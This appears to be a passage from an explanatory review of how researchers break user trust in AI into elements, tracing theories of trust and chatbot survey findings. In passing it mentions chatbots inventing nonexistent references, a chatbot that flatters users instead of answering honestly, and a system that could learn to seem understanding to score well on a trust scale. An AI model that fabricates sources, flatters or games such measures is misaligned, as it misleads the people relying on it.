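# How researchers divide user trust in AI into elements: dependability, predictability, alignment, ease of use and transparency

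## What it means to divide trust into elements

Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and several neighbouring fields study trust in artificial intelligence. They want to know when users will depend on a system such as a chatbot, a driving aid or a medical decision tool, and whether those users are right to. Many researchers divide trust into named elements, write questionnaire statements for each, and then combine or compare the answers. Five elements recur, with some variation in wording: dependability, predictability, alignment, ease of use and transparency.

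### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a user's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and could harm them. This is close to a much-cited definition by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers have not settled on one definition, though. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2020) list eleven definitions found in a survey of studies. Lee and See's is the most common, but only about 11 per cent of the studies surveyed use it.

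A system's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, whether or not any user perceives them. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the system's advice. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) also distinguishes between trust, trustworthiness and reliance, and adds that people often trust untrustworthy models.

A student might ask a chatbot for six essay references and get plausible titles with authors, journals and page numbers, even though none of the articles exists. If the student is willing to rely on the list, they trust something that isn't trustworthy. According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), users judge trustworthiness from cues, so their accuracy depends on whether the system provides relevant cues and whether they notice and use them. Tidy formatting is easy to notice, but it is almost no evidence that an article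 exists. A link to the article would be a better cue, provided the student clicks on it.

Suppose the student doubts the list but includes the references anyway because the essay is due in twenty minutes. The student is then relying on the list without trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a cross-cultural study of moral advice. Participants reported less trust in AI advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either.

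A user can also trust a trustworthy system without relying on it. The chatbot might search a library catalogue and return six real articles, and the student might trust it completely but do the search by hand because the department forbids AI tools.

For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four. One interviewee, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped trusting it for more complex work "when I started looking up the references and they were not existing". The surveyed students trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources out of eleven tasks, giving it an average of 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.05 for summarising.

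Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on a chatbot, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust requires a partner with motives such as goodwill. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and the evidence is that they do. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Questionnaire research on trust in AI depends only on whether people treat AI this way.

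### The five elements

Each of the five elements is a belief the user holds about the system. The sentences in the right-hand column are invented and continue the example of the references.

| Element | What the user believes | What a user might say |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | The system will do its job correctly when the user needs it | "If I ask for references, I get real ones." |
| Predictability | The system behaves consistently, so the user can tell what it will do | "I know what sort of list I'm going to get." |
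| Alignment | The system serves the user's goals and values | "It works towards the essay I actually want to write." |
| Ease of use | Working with the system takes little effort | "I just type the question." |
| Transparency | The user can see or understand how the system works and reaches its outputs | "I can see where each reference came from." |

Dependability and predictability are easy to confuse, partly because "reliability" can mean either. A chatbot that returned fake references every time would be predictable but not dependable. Researchers also tend to treat dependability as the whole of trust rather than as one element of it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) defines trust as "a judgment of dependability in situations characterized by vulnerability". Under that definition, transparency and ease of use can at most be reasons for judging a system dependable.

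Another source of confusion is that several of these names can also describe the machine. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* uses seven attributes and assigns five of them, including statistical reliability and understandability, to the automation, and only two, familiarity and dependence, to the user. If a chatbot displays every step of its search in a form that a student cannot follow, an engineer could fairly call it transparent while the student gives it a low rating for transparency.

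Alignment needs the most careful definition, because AI researchers mostly use the word for a technical property, namely whether a model's behaviour matches the values or goals it ought to serve. They assess this, for instance, by comparing the model's answers with human preferences or a set of moral standards. As an element of trust, alignment means the match that a user perceives. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines perceived value alignment as how far a person who has used an artificial agent, and watched what it does, feels that its values, goals and preferences match their own. The paper opens with the example of an assistant that handles a lecturer's email. A student asks for more time after a family emergency. The assistant has access to the rules and the lecturer's past decisions, and it refuses in line with those decisions,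 but the lecturer would have said yes.

Users cannot see a system's internal objectives, so they have to judge them from its behaviour, and they can judge wrongly. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to score well on their scale might learn to seem as if it understands when it does not.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is the closest precedent for naming alignment as a part of trust. It separates "competence trust", the belief that an assistant has the skills for its job, from "alignment trust", the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Alignment trust is not quite the same as perceived fit, because a user can believe that a company means well and still find that its assistant keeps taking an essay in the wrong direction.

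No published study appears to use exactly these five names. They summarise labels that recur across the literature, and nobody has validated them together as a scale. Among studies of chatbot users, Bouyzourn and Birch come closest, with seven elements taken from earlier work by Choudhury and Shamszare: expertise, predictability, transparency, human-likeness, ease of use, risk and reputation. Predictability, transparency and ease of use appear in both lists. The five names omit expertise, the belief that a system is knowledgeable and competent. This is a real gap because much of what people mean by dependability presupposes expertise.

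Other lists include only some of these five elements. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Regona, Yiğitcanlar and Hon, singles out transparency, reliability, predictability and ethical alignment, but leaves out ease of use. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI*, by Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), has five different headings: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Its scores describe how mature a system's trustworthiness is rather than what a user believes. The labels are also older than chatbots. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) cites earlier work on automation that includes dependability, predictability, understandability and ease of use, though across several lists.

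### Elements, antecedents and items

Many disputes about these lists are about whether something is an element of trust, meaning a part of it, or an antecedent, meaning a cause of trust that isn't part of it. Hunger, for example, can make a person irritable, but it isn't part of irritability. An item is a single statement or question in a questionnaire, and researchers can write items for both elements and antecedents.

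Studies disagree on whether ease of use is an element of trust. Bouyzourn and Birch list it among their elements. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) measures it separately, next to perceived usefulness, and builds its trust items from benevolence, integrity and competence. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of language models in software engineering, classifies goal alignment, transparency and usability as antecedents of trust. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) places all perceptions of a system's trustworthiness before trust, in a model where perceptions shape attitudes and attitudes shape behaviour. If that model is right, none of the five is strictly an element of trust. Hegemann and colleagues keep perceived alignment outside trust, reasoning that a person can trust an agent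 with a task while the agent pursues outcomes the person would reject.

Whether a study treats transparency as an element of trust or as an antecedent, a possible cause of trust, affects what the study can find. Suppose a company adds explanations to its chatbot and wants to know whether users now trust it more. If transparency is an element, its items count towards the trust score, which will probably rise as soon as users notice the explanations, even if nobody has become more willing to depend on the chatbot. If transparency is an antecedent, the company has to measure that willingness separately and may find no increase. A scale that includes transparency in its definition of trust therefore cannot show whether transparency increases trust. Everett and colleagues call the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust mixed, and Duenser and Douglas (2024), in *Who to Trust, How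 and Why*, complain that people often assume transparency promotes trust when the evidence is neither abundant nor clear.

Everett and colleagues, however, doubt that researchers can, or even should, fully separate expectations of what a system can do from trust itself, because people who say they trust a tool often just mean that they think it performs well. They also point out that perceived ability and reported trust do not correlate perfectly, so the two cannot be identical. It seems that the boundary between them is partly a convention, and that researchers need to set it before they collect data.

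A paper's terms do not always show where it draws the line between trust and its antecedents. Bouyzourn and Birch speak of dimensions of trust, but they use the seven ratings to predict a separate rating of overall trust, as one would with antecedents. Questionnaires can also mix the two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes ten trust items about a fact-checking system. One concerns whether the developers built it to act in the user's best interest, which is a belief about alignment. Another concerns whether the user would hesitate to use its information, which is much closer to willingness to depend. Averaging all ten items would mix reasons for trusting with trust itself.

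### Ratings, correlation and regression

Respondents usually rate their agreement with each item on a scale, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Some items are negative, such as a statement that the system is not truthful. Researchers reverse the answers to these by subtracting them from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4 and a higher number always means a more favorable view of the system. Then they typically average the answers to the items that belong to one element.

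Researchers use several questionnaire items to measure trust because it is a latent construct, which means they can't observe it directly and must infer it from people's answers. They use statistics such as Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis to check whether answers to the items are correlated.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings move together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent tendency and 1 means they always rise together. In the Edinburgh survey, predictability had a correlation of 0.286 with overall trust, so students who found ChatGPT more predictable had a modest tendency to trust it more. Expertise had a stronger correlation with trust, at 0.551.

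Regression estimates how much each rating adds when the others stay the same. When Bouyzourn and Birch put all seven elements into one regression, the coefficient for predictability fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. The coefficient for expertise was 0.34, so the model would predict a gap of about a third of a point in trust between two students who differed by one point on expertise and gave the same ratings on the other six elements.

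The two results for predictability are compatible. Students who rated ChatGPT as predictable also tended to rate it as expert, so predictability adds little to the regression once expertise and the other ratings are included. Predictability may still matter, because consistent answers may help persuade a student that the chatbot is expert. The regression would then attribute some of predictability's effect to expertise. Neither result establishes a cause, since students who already trust ChatGPT may rate it generously on everything.

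An overall score can also hide the reasons behind it. Suppose Anna rates a chatbot 5 for dependability, 5 for predictability, 2 for alignment, 4 for ease of use and 2 for transparency, while Joe gives it 2, 3, 5, 5 and 3. Both average 3.6. Anna trusts the chatbot because its answers have been correct, so a single invented reference might seriously damage her trust. Joe already suspects that some answers are wrong, but he likes the chatbot because it is easy to use and seems to be on his side. Better accuracy would address Joe's main reservation but do little about Anna's doubts over alignment and transparency.

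Two users can also have the same total score on a single element for different reasons. Hegemann and colleagues split perceived alignment into whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether its actions reflect it. A user who feels understood but rejects what the system does can have the same total as a user who likes the results but does not feel understood. For the first user, the system may lack the capability or permissions to act well. For the second, the fault is more likely to be in how the system communicates. The researchers therefore recommend reporting both scores alongside the total.

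## Theories that supplied the names of the elements

The names predictability and dependability come from a study of couples. Alignment developed from the older terms benevolence and purpose, and transparency from a category that automation researchers called process. Ease of use comes from research on why people adopt software. The theorists behind these names disagreed about whether the qualities they listed were parts of trust or reasons for it.

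### Predictability, dependability and faith

In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in a romantic partner has three components: predictability, dependability and faith. A predictable partner acts consistently, so their past behaviour is a good guide to what they will do next. Dependability is a judgement about the partner's character rather than their separate acts, for example that they are honest or keep promises. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring in situations the couple has never faced.

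Suppose Maria's husband has picked up their daughter from school every Tuesday for a year. When Maria expects him to be there next Tuesday, she is relying on his predictability. If she concludes that he generally keeps his word, and so expects him to turn up for a hospital appointment too, she sees him as dependable. She needs faith to believe that he would look after her through a long illness, because she has never been seriously ill.

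The meaning of dependability has changed since then. Researchers who ask about a chatbot's dependability usually want to know whether it gets things right, but a husband who often makes mistakes in arithmetic can still be dependable in the original sense.

Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, describes the three components as levels of abstraction, from a partner's concrete behaviour, through their dispositions, to their motives. In the 1985 theory, the components also develop in order. Predictability comes first because new partners can only watch what the other person does. Dependability follows once they have seen enough to judge character, and faith comes last. Rempel now calls the original study seriously under-powered, meaning it had too few participants to give firm results, and treats its findings as preliminary.

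Later evidence supports the three components more strongly than their order. Campbell and Camanto (2025), in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, compared 387 people who had been with their partner for under six months with 460 who had been together for more than five years. If trust builds in stages, the long-term group should have scored higher, but both groups scored about equally high on all three components, with the new couples slightly ahead. Campbell and Camanto did not follow the same couples over time, so they cannot rule out growth within a relationship. But couples who lost trust had presumably often separated before reaching five years, which should have raised the long-term group's scores and makes the lack of a difference harder for the theory to explain.

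### Muir's extension to machines

Bonnie Muir applied the three components to machines in papers published in 1987 and 1994. According to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), she arranged them as the columns of a grid. The rows were three expectations that the sociologist Bernard Barber thought people have of one another: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will put other people's interests before their own when duty requires it.

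For Muir, a machine's predictability is the consistency of its actions, and its dependability is how far an operator can rely on the whole machine rather than on particular parts of it. Faith is the expectation that the machine will keep performing in situations the operator has not seen. Faith changed the most when Muir applied the terms to machines instead of couples. She still labelled it faith "in motives", but motives are almost absent from the entries in her grid, which mostly describe a machine that will continue to be dependable or responsible.

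Muir expected operators' trust in machines to develop through the same stages as trust between couples. Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated milk pasteurising plant, where operators could control the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller that sometimes made errors. Operators rated their overall trust in the pump, its predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. The researchers then checked which of the last three ratings best predicted overall trust at different points in the experiment.

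Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order. This makes some sense in hindsight, since a new operator hasn't yet seen how the machine behaves. The result shows which belief mattered most at each stage, not that trust grew. Muir and Moray found that trust itself changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions, and depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed.

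Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba and got a third answer, with dependability the best predictor of overall trust throughout. After the students first used the automatic pump, their dependability ratings alone accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45 per cent for faith and 42 per cent for predictability. These figures are less decisive than they look because the degrees of freedom imply that only nine students were in that analysis. At two of the four points, the ratings for predictability and dependability were also too closely correlated for a regression to separate them properly.

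In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues ran two more versions of the experiment, one with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability came first again, and predictability and faith became important later. Lee worked on both projects, so these are not fully independent replications. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original experiment. The Tsukuba students left the pump on automatic about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for Muir and Moray's operators. The students' low confidence in their manual control may also have contributed.

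Muir's original order has some support from outside the laboratory. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of workers adapting to computerised plants. The workers' trust began with trial and error, moved to understanding how the technology worked, and ended in faith. Because a handful of studies have produced three different orders, there is little reason to assume that a chatbot user has to find the system predictable before finding it dependable.

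### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used theory of trust at work comes from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control that party. Three judgements about the other party influence this willingness. Singh and Mayer restate them for AI in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. Ability is how good the other party seems to be at the task. Benevolence is how strongly one expects it to try to act in one's interest. Integrity is how consistently it seems to follow values one finds acceptable.

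Expertise and much of what people now mean by dependability derive from ability. Alignment is usually traced to benevolence, but arguably it derives from integrity too, because a user's belief about alignment covers both goals and values. In an example from Singh and Mayer, a bank uses an AI system that favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who object to discrimination against single people could judge that the system is benevolent towards them but lacks integrity. They would have trouble saying whether it is aligned with them, because it serves their goal of getting a mortgage but violates their values.

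The wording used to define benevolence has also shifted. In Singh and Mayer's version, the other party seeks one's benefit. Lee and See, summarising the same 1995 theory, describe it as the extent to which the other party's intentions and motivations are "aligned with those of the trustor". The two usually coincide, but a doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold is trying to benefit a patient who wants something else. Similarly, a student might rate a chatbot as badly aligned because it declined to write their essay, even while admitting that the refusal was good for them.

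Mayer and his colleagues treated judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity as antecedents of trust, whereas Rempel and colleagues treated predictability, dependability and faith as components of trust itself. A researcher who combines Rempel's predictability with Mayer's benevolence is therefore mixing a component of trust with an antecedent, even if the questionnaire items for the two look alike.

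### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See wanted to explain why people rely on automation when they shouldn't and reject it when it would help. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground. Lee and See argued that people need three kinds of information to trust a system appropriately, and they took these three kinds from earlier work by Lee and Moray.

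Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and capable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether someone is using it as they intended. Even after years of good performance, the crew of the Royal Majesty could still have been in trouble, because they also needed to know how the system worked out the ship's position and what it did when its satellite signal failed.

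People also infer one kind of information from another. A user who sees good results may assume that the method is sound, and a user who knows what a system is for may guess how well it performs. When these inferences contradict each other or what the user sees, trust is likely to fall. Lee and See add that trust is usually more stable when it has several bases than when it has one. On this account, someone like Anna, who trusts a chatbot because its answers have been correct, has fragile trust.

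In 2011, Harrison McKnight and colleagues tried to describe trust in technology without using human qualities. *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, by Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, lists the framework's three dimensions: functionality, reliability and helpfulness. Functionality is whether the technology can do what the user needs, and reliability is whether it operates consistently. Bisconti and colleagues define helpfulness as usefulness to the user, but McKnight's team meant something narrower, the sort of assistance that a program's help function gives. Software could score well on that even if its maker were selling the user's data. These terms avoid describing a machine as benevolent, but they also leave out most of what people now mean by alignment.

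The four theories line up roughly as follows.

| What the person judges | Lee and See | Rempel and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | McKnight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the other party does | Performance | Predictability | Ability | Functionality |
| How it goes about it | Process | Dependability | Integrity | Reliability |
| Why it does it | Purpose | Faith | Benevolence | Helpfulness |

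The rows are only approximate. For example, faith and benevolence may be distinct even in trust between people. *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a study of 605 people, found the same three components of trust between partners, but benevolence emerged as a fourth when the study added a second questionnaire.

Predictability is particularly hard to classify. Lee and See sorted the terms in fourteen earlier lists into performance, process or purpose, but not always consistently. They describe predictability as a characteristic of performance, but put it under process in a list from 1967. Their entry for Rempel and colleagues replaces predictability with "reliability", the word Rempel now uses for dependability. They also explain dependability as consistent behaviour, which is close to what the couples study meant by predictability. Anyone who builds a questionnaire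 from these sources could easily write the same item for two elements.

Transparency comes from process, where Lee and See place terms such as openness, which between colleagues means a willingness to give and receive ideas, and understanding, the second of Zuboff's stages. They also compare process with understandability, a term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Process is broader than transparency, however. According to Lee and See, operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if those algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. Transparency as an element of trust keeps only the first condition, so understanding a system better can give a user good reason to trust it less, as when a student learns that a chatbot composed its references from patterns in text without looking anything up.

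Transparency and predictability are also linked. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a study of railway automation, describes a first stage of trust in which operators form an accurate mental model that lets them understand the system and predict what it will do. If trust begins this way, users who rate a system highly on one of these elements will often rate it highly on the other.

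### Ease of use

Ease of use comes from a theory of technology acceptance, not a theory of trust. In 1989 Fred Davis, an information-systems researcher (not the Davis of the 1995 trust model), proposed the technology acceptance model to explain why people accept some computer programs and ignore others. The model rests on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a program would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort.

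Davis tested questionnaires about usefulness and ease of use in two studies, with a total of 152 users and four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with reported use in one study and at 0.85 with expected use in the other. For perceived ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Regression suggested that ease of use mattered mainly because it made a program seem more useful, which is plausible, since people get more done with software that is easy to use. Davis did not measure trust, and a person can find a program easy and useful, and use it every day, without considering whether it might harm them.

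Cynthia Corritore, Beverly Kracher and Susan Wiedenbeck included ease of use in a theory of trust in websites in 2003. They proposed that three perceptions affect whether a visitor trusts a site: its credibility, its ease of use and the risk involved in using it. They divided credibility into honesty, expertise, predictability and reputation. Five of Bouyzourn and Birch's seven elements, all but transparency and human-likeness, have the same names in this model. However, Corritore and her colleagues treated these perceptions as influences on trust, so their model alone does not justify calling ease of use a part of trust.

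Ease of use arguably should affect trust in a website. Someone who can't find an online shop's returns policy may suspect that the shop is hiding it, or that it will be as careless with deliveries as it is with its website. The visitor is treating ease of use as evidence about the people running the site. This argument is weaker for chatbots. Typing a question is equally easy whether the answer is right or wrong, so a student can learn very little from ease of use about whether the references in an answer exist. Ease of use may still increase trust without giving the user much reason for it.

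### Three layers of trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 review covers 101 papers on trust in automation, published between 2002 and 2013. Their model divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the workload, the risk, or the user's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar systems, and some develops during use.

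Four of the five elements belong to the part of learned trust that develops during use. Dependability and predictability fall under the system's performance, and ease of use and transparency fall under its design features. The model has no separate category for alignment. In Lee's account of the model, design features shape how people perceive performance, and those perceptions shape trust. Transparency would then affect trust less directly than dependability does.

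The model also shows what a questionnaire about the five elements leaves out. Suppose two students hold the same beliefs about a chatbot and rate it identically on every element, but one has always been wary of machines and the other has an essay due in an hour. They could easily differ in how willing they are to depend on the chatbot, and their ratings would not explain why.

The disposition in Hoff and Bashir's term "dispositional trust" is the user's, whereas dependability, in the theory of trust between couples and in Muir's version for machines, is a judgement about the disposition of the partner or the machine.

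### Whether a machine can be benevolent

The main objection to borrowing from these theories is that a machine has no intentions, so it cannot mean well or badly. *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers by Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, therefore treats honesty and benevolence as less relevant to AI than to people, and puts more weight on ability. Bisconti and colleagues report a similar worry, that technology lacks free choice and moral agency. This objection is narrower than the philosophical claim that nobody can trust a machine at all, because someone could accept that people trust chatbots and still think benevolence is the wrong thing to ask about.

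Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, although they regard loyalty, benevolence and shared values as the most central features of trust between people. They give two reasons why intentions can still matter to trust in automation. First, designers build automation for a purpose, so it embodies their intentions, and a user who knows that purpose can judge it. Second, people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it has human characteristics such as speech.

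For chatbots, the first reply has become weaker and the second stronger. An autopilot does more or less what its designers specified, but Bisconti and colleagues point out that systems based on machine learning can form or change their own decision rules, which leaves less of their behaviour under human control. A company might want its chatbot to give honest answers and end up with one that flatters people, in which case the designers' intentions would be a poor guide to what the system does. The second reply is stronger because a chatbot converses in ordinary language, which gives users far more encouragement to see motives in it than the operator of a pump had.

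Singh and Mayer instead propose judging the AI together with the organisation that uses it. They are wary of treating the system as if it had a mind, because that hides the people and companies responsible for what it does. Mayer and his colleagues meant their theory to apply to groups and organisations as well as individuals, and a bank can have interests and policies. Because a loan applicant has no personal relationship with the software in the bank's back office, Singh and Mayer suggest that the applicant should judge benevolence by whether the bank and its system protect the interests of people like the applicant.

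Rempel now thinks that the core of trust is certainty about an expectation, so people can trust almost anything, including AI. Under this definition, a machine doesn't need intentions to be trusted, but trust becomes very broad. Because a person could be just as certain that an enemy will harm them, Rempel limits "trust" to positive expectations and calls the negative kind distrust. Even this narrower definition may be too broad. Everett and colleagues' participants were reluctant to say they trusted the moon to return, though its return is about as certain as anything can be. People seem to mean more than confidence by "trust", and goodwill may be part of it.

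Some evidence also suggests that people respond differently to machines and humans even when both cooperate. Lee and See describe a brain-imaging study in which people played a game that rewards mutual cooperation. Two brain regions became active when a human partner cooperated, but only one of them did when the partner was a computer. The study doesn't show which part of trust is missing with a machine. Lee and See suggest that trust between people is mutual, because each person knows that the other is judging them and may behave well to earn trust. The automation they were writing about had no such awareness and did not try to earn trust.

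Researchers can also keep a moral word but give it a technical meaning. In Lee's version of the pasteurising experiment, the pump's "competence" meant how well it delivered the requested flow of milk. Its "responsibility", a term descended from Barber's duty to put others first, meant how well it maintained the volume of milk in the main vat. Responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine experimental conditions, whereas Muir and Moray had found competence to be the better predictor. Both ratings concerned how well the pump did its job, and their overall correlation was 0.79, so the result does not show that the students believed the pump cared about them.

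Judging the makers along with the machine is also difficult because there are often several of them. Singh and Mayer give the example of a rental car, which may be built by one company, owned by another, maintained by a third and driven by someone else. Similarly, a student using a chatbot on a university library's website may trust the library but not the company whose model writes the answers. If the student rated whether "the system" acts in their interests, researchers could not tell which of the two the student had in mind.

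## Surveys and interviews with chatbot users

The theories do not establish which beliefs matter most to chatbot users, so researchers have asked them. Across the studies, people trust a chatbot more when they think it is competent. The findings on predictability, ease of use and transparency are much less consistent, partly because researchers asked about different things and sometimes used the same word with different meanings.

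### Customer-service chatbots in Norway

For *What Makes Users Trust a Chatbot for Customer Service?* (2018), Asbjørn Følstad, Cecilie Nordheim and Cato Bjørkli interviewed thirteen people who had used customer service chatbots. Some of the influences on trust that the researchers identified concerned the chatbot itself: how well it interpreted requests, how good its advice was, how human it seemed, how it presented itself and whether it looked professional. Others concerned the setting, such as the company's brand, security and privacy, and how risky the topic of the request was. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common each influence is, but they can reveal some that a list based on theory would miss.

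The same researchers, Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli, then ran a larger study, *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service* (2019). They invited people to fill in a questionnaire just after talking to one of four Norwegian companies' chatbots. They discarded 21 of the 175 responses, mostly for being incomplete or careless, which left 154 people aged 18 to 83. Asking participants about a conversation they had just had is better than asking them about chatbots in general. However, 57 per cent had used a chatbot only one to three times before, and many customer-service chatbots of the time did little more than answer frequently asked questions.

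Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7, along with seven possible predictors of it: expertise, predictability, human-likeness, ease of use, risk, reputation, and their own propensity to trust technology. Most of the list came from Corritore and her colleagues' model of trust in websites, but Nordheim and colleagues left out its honesty factor, so the study has no separate rating for alignment. They did not ask about transparency either. Dependability is mostly covered by expertise, whose items included whether the chatbot had answered the question and whether it was well equipped for its task.

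The seven predictors accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in trust, after adjustment for the number of predictors. Three were statistically significant: expertise (β = 0.31), propensity to trust technology (β = 0.18) and risk (β = −0.17). β is a standardised coefficient, measured in standard deviations (how widely ratings spread around their average) rather than points on the rating scale.

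Ease of use (0.13) and predictability (0.12) were not significant, but their coefficients are still weak evidence for an effect. If a factor had no effect, chance would produce a coefficient at least that large in roughly one study out of twelve. Reputation had a coefficient of almost zero. Human-likeness had a coefficient of 0.17, the same size as the one for risk, and narrowly missed significance.

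### How a ceiling can hide the effect of ease of use

Users rated ease of use 6.29 out of 7 on average. Nordheim and colleagues suggest that it predicted little because users hardly differed on it, which is known as a ceiling effect. They think a chatbot that was hard to use might well lose people's trust.

A survey can find only a weak relationship between ease of use and trust when nearly all respondents find their chatbot easy to use, even if a badly designed chatbot would seriously damage trust. Suppose trust falls by half a point for every point lost in ease of use. If users' ease-of-use ratings ranged from 1 to 7, those who found the chatbot hardest to use would trust it three points less than those who found it easiest, and the difference would probably show up even in a small survey. But if almost everyone answers 6 or 7, ease of use can account for a difference of only half a point,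 which is hard to detect among the other influences on trust.

The way the researchers recruited participants may have inflated the ease-of-use scores. They invited people at the end of a conversation, so customers who found the chatbot too awkward and gave up may never have seen the invitation. The researchers also removed two of the five ease-of-use items after a statistical check of how the items grouped together. The removed items were about whether the chatbot was flexible and whether it was easy to get it to do what the user wanted. The other three were about whether it was easy to learn, easy to use and clear to talk to. Most people can type a question into a box, so it isn't surprising that participants agreed with these three. They might have agreed less that it was easy to get what they wanted.

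The ceiling doesn't explain everything, though. Risk ratings clustered near the bottom of the scale, averaging 2.12, but still predicted trust. Standardising the coefficients also makes ease of use look weaker than it is. On the original scale, a one-point difference in ease of use goes with a difference of about 0.14 points in trust, compared with about 0.21 for expertise. The standardised coefficient for expertise is more than twice as large, partly because users' ratings of expertise varied more.

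*Do trusting belief and social presence matter* (2025), a more recent survey of customer-service chatbots, did find that perceived ease of use influences trust, as do perceived usefulness, propensity to trust technology and social presence (the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something). This is consistent with the Norwegian result being specific to four chatbots that nearly everyone found easy to use. But the two studies also used different sets of predictors, and that difference alone could change the result for ease of use.

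Predictability averaged 5.54, so it had more room to vary, but it correlated at 0.61 with expertise and added little to the regression once expertise was included. Nordheim and colleagues call it redundant in this setting.

### What customers wrote in their own words

The questionnaire also asked, "What makes you experience trust in this chatbot?" Of the 146 people who gave a meaningful answer, 28.1 per cent mentioned correct or relevant answers, 18.5 per cent quick responses, 17.1 per cent the company's brand and 16.4 per cent clear, concrete answers. Only 6.2 per cent mentioned human-likeness, and the same share mentioned low risk. Nothing resembling predictability came up often enough to form a category.

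The seven predictors did not include speed or the company's brand, so the regression could not have shown that they mattered. The predictor called reputation was about what other people thought of the chatbot, which many customers had probably never heard anyone mention. But they did know the company, and one wrote that they trusted the service provider and expected its chatbot to be equally credible. These customers' trust in the chatbot came partly from their trust in the company.

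The category closest to alignment was one the researchers named "absence of marketing". It covered six people who liked feeling that the chatbot put the customer first, one of whom praised it for "No buying pressure :-)". Customers may still care whether a chatbot is on their side, even though very few mentioned it. Somebody who asks a bank's chatbot for an account number and gets it has no particular reason to think about the bank's motives, but might think about them a great deal if the chatbot offered a loan instead.

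*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026), a position paper, argues that users respond less to transparency than to fluent language, human-like behaviour, consistency and quick replies. The Norwegian answers partly support this. Speed was the second most common reason, and 9.6 per cent of respondents mentioned answers that sounded professional. But accuracy was the most common reason, and few respondents mentioned human-likeness. Some apparent responses to style may also be sensible, since a customer can act on a clear answer more easily than on a vague one.

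Free-text answers show what comes to respondents' minds, which isn't always what most influences their trust. The question was also worded as if respondents trusted the chatbot, and eleven of them said they didn't or that trust was irrelevant. One wrote, "Trust is a concept I will not use on not-living things," but still thought chatbots were well suited to easy tasks such as finding a bank account number.

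The importance of expertise is the best-supported result, because expertise came first in both the regression and the free text, but the regression may exaggerate its lead. When the researchers checked which items went together, "I trust this chatbot" was more closely associated with the expertise items than with the group formed by the other trust items. If people take "I trust it" and "it is competent" to mean much the same thing, one will predict the other very well, whatever causes trust.

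### Trust as a single score among ChatGPT users

Choudhury and Shamszare (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use of ChatGPT*, surveyed 607 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT at least once a month. The survey ran in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Respondents answered seven items about trust, on a scale from 1 to 4, covering whether ChatGPT was competent, reliable, transparent, dependable, harmless, honest and secure.

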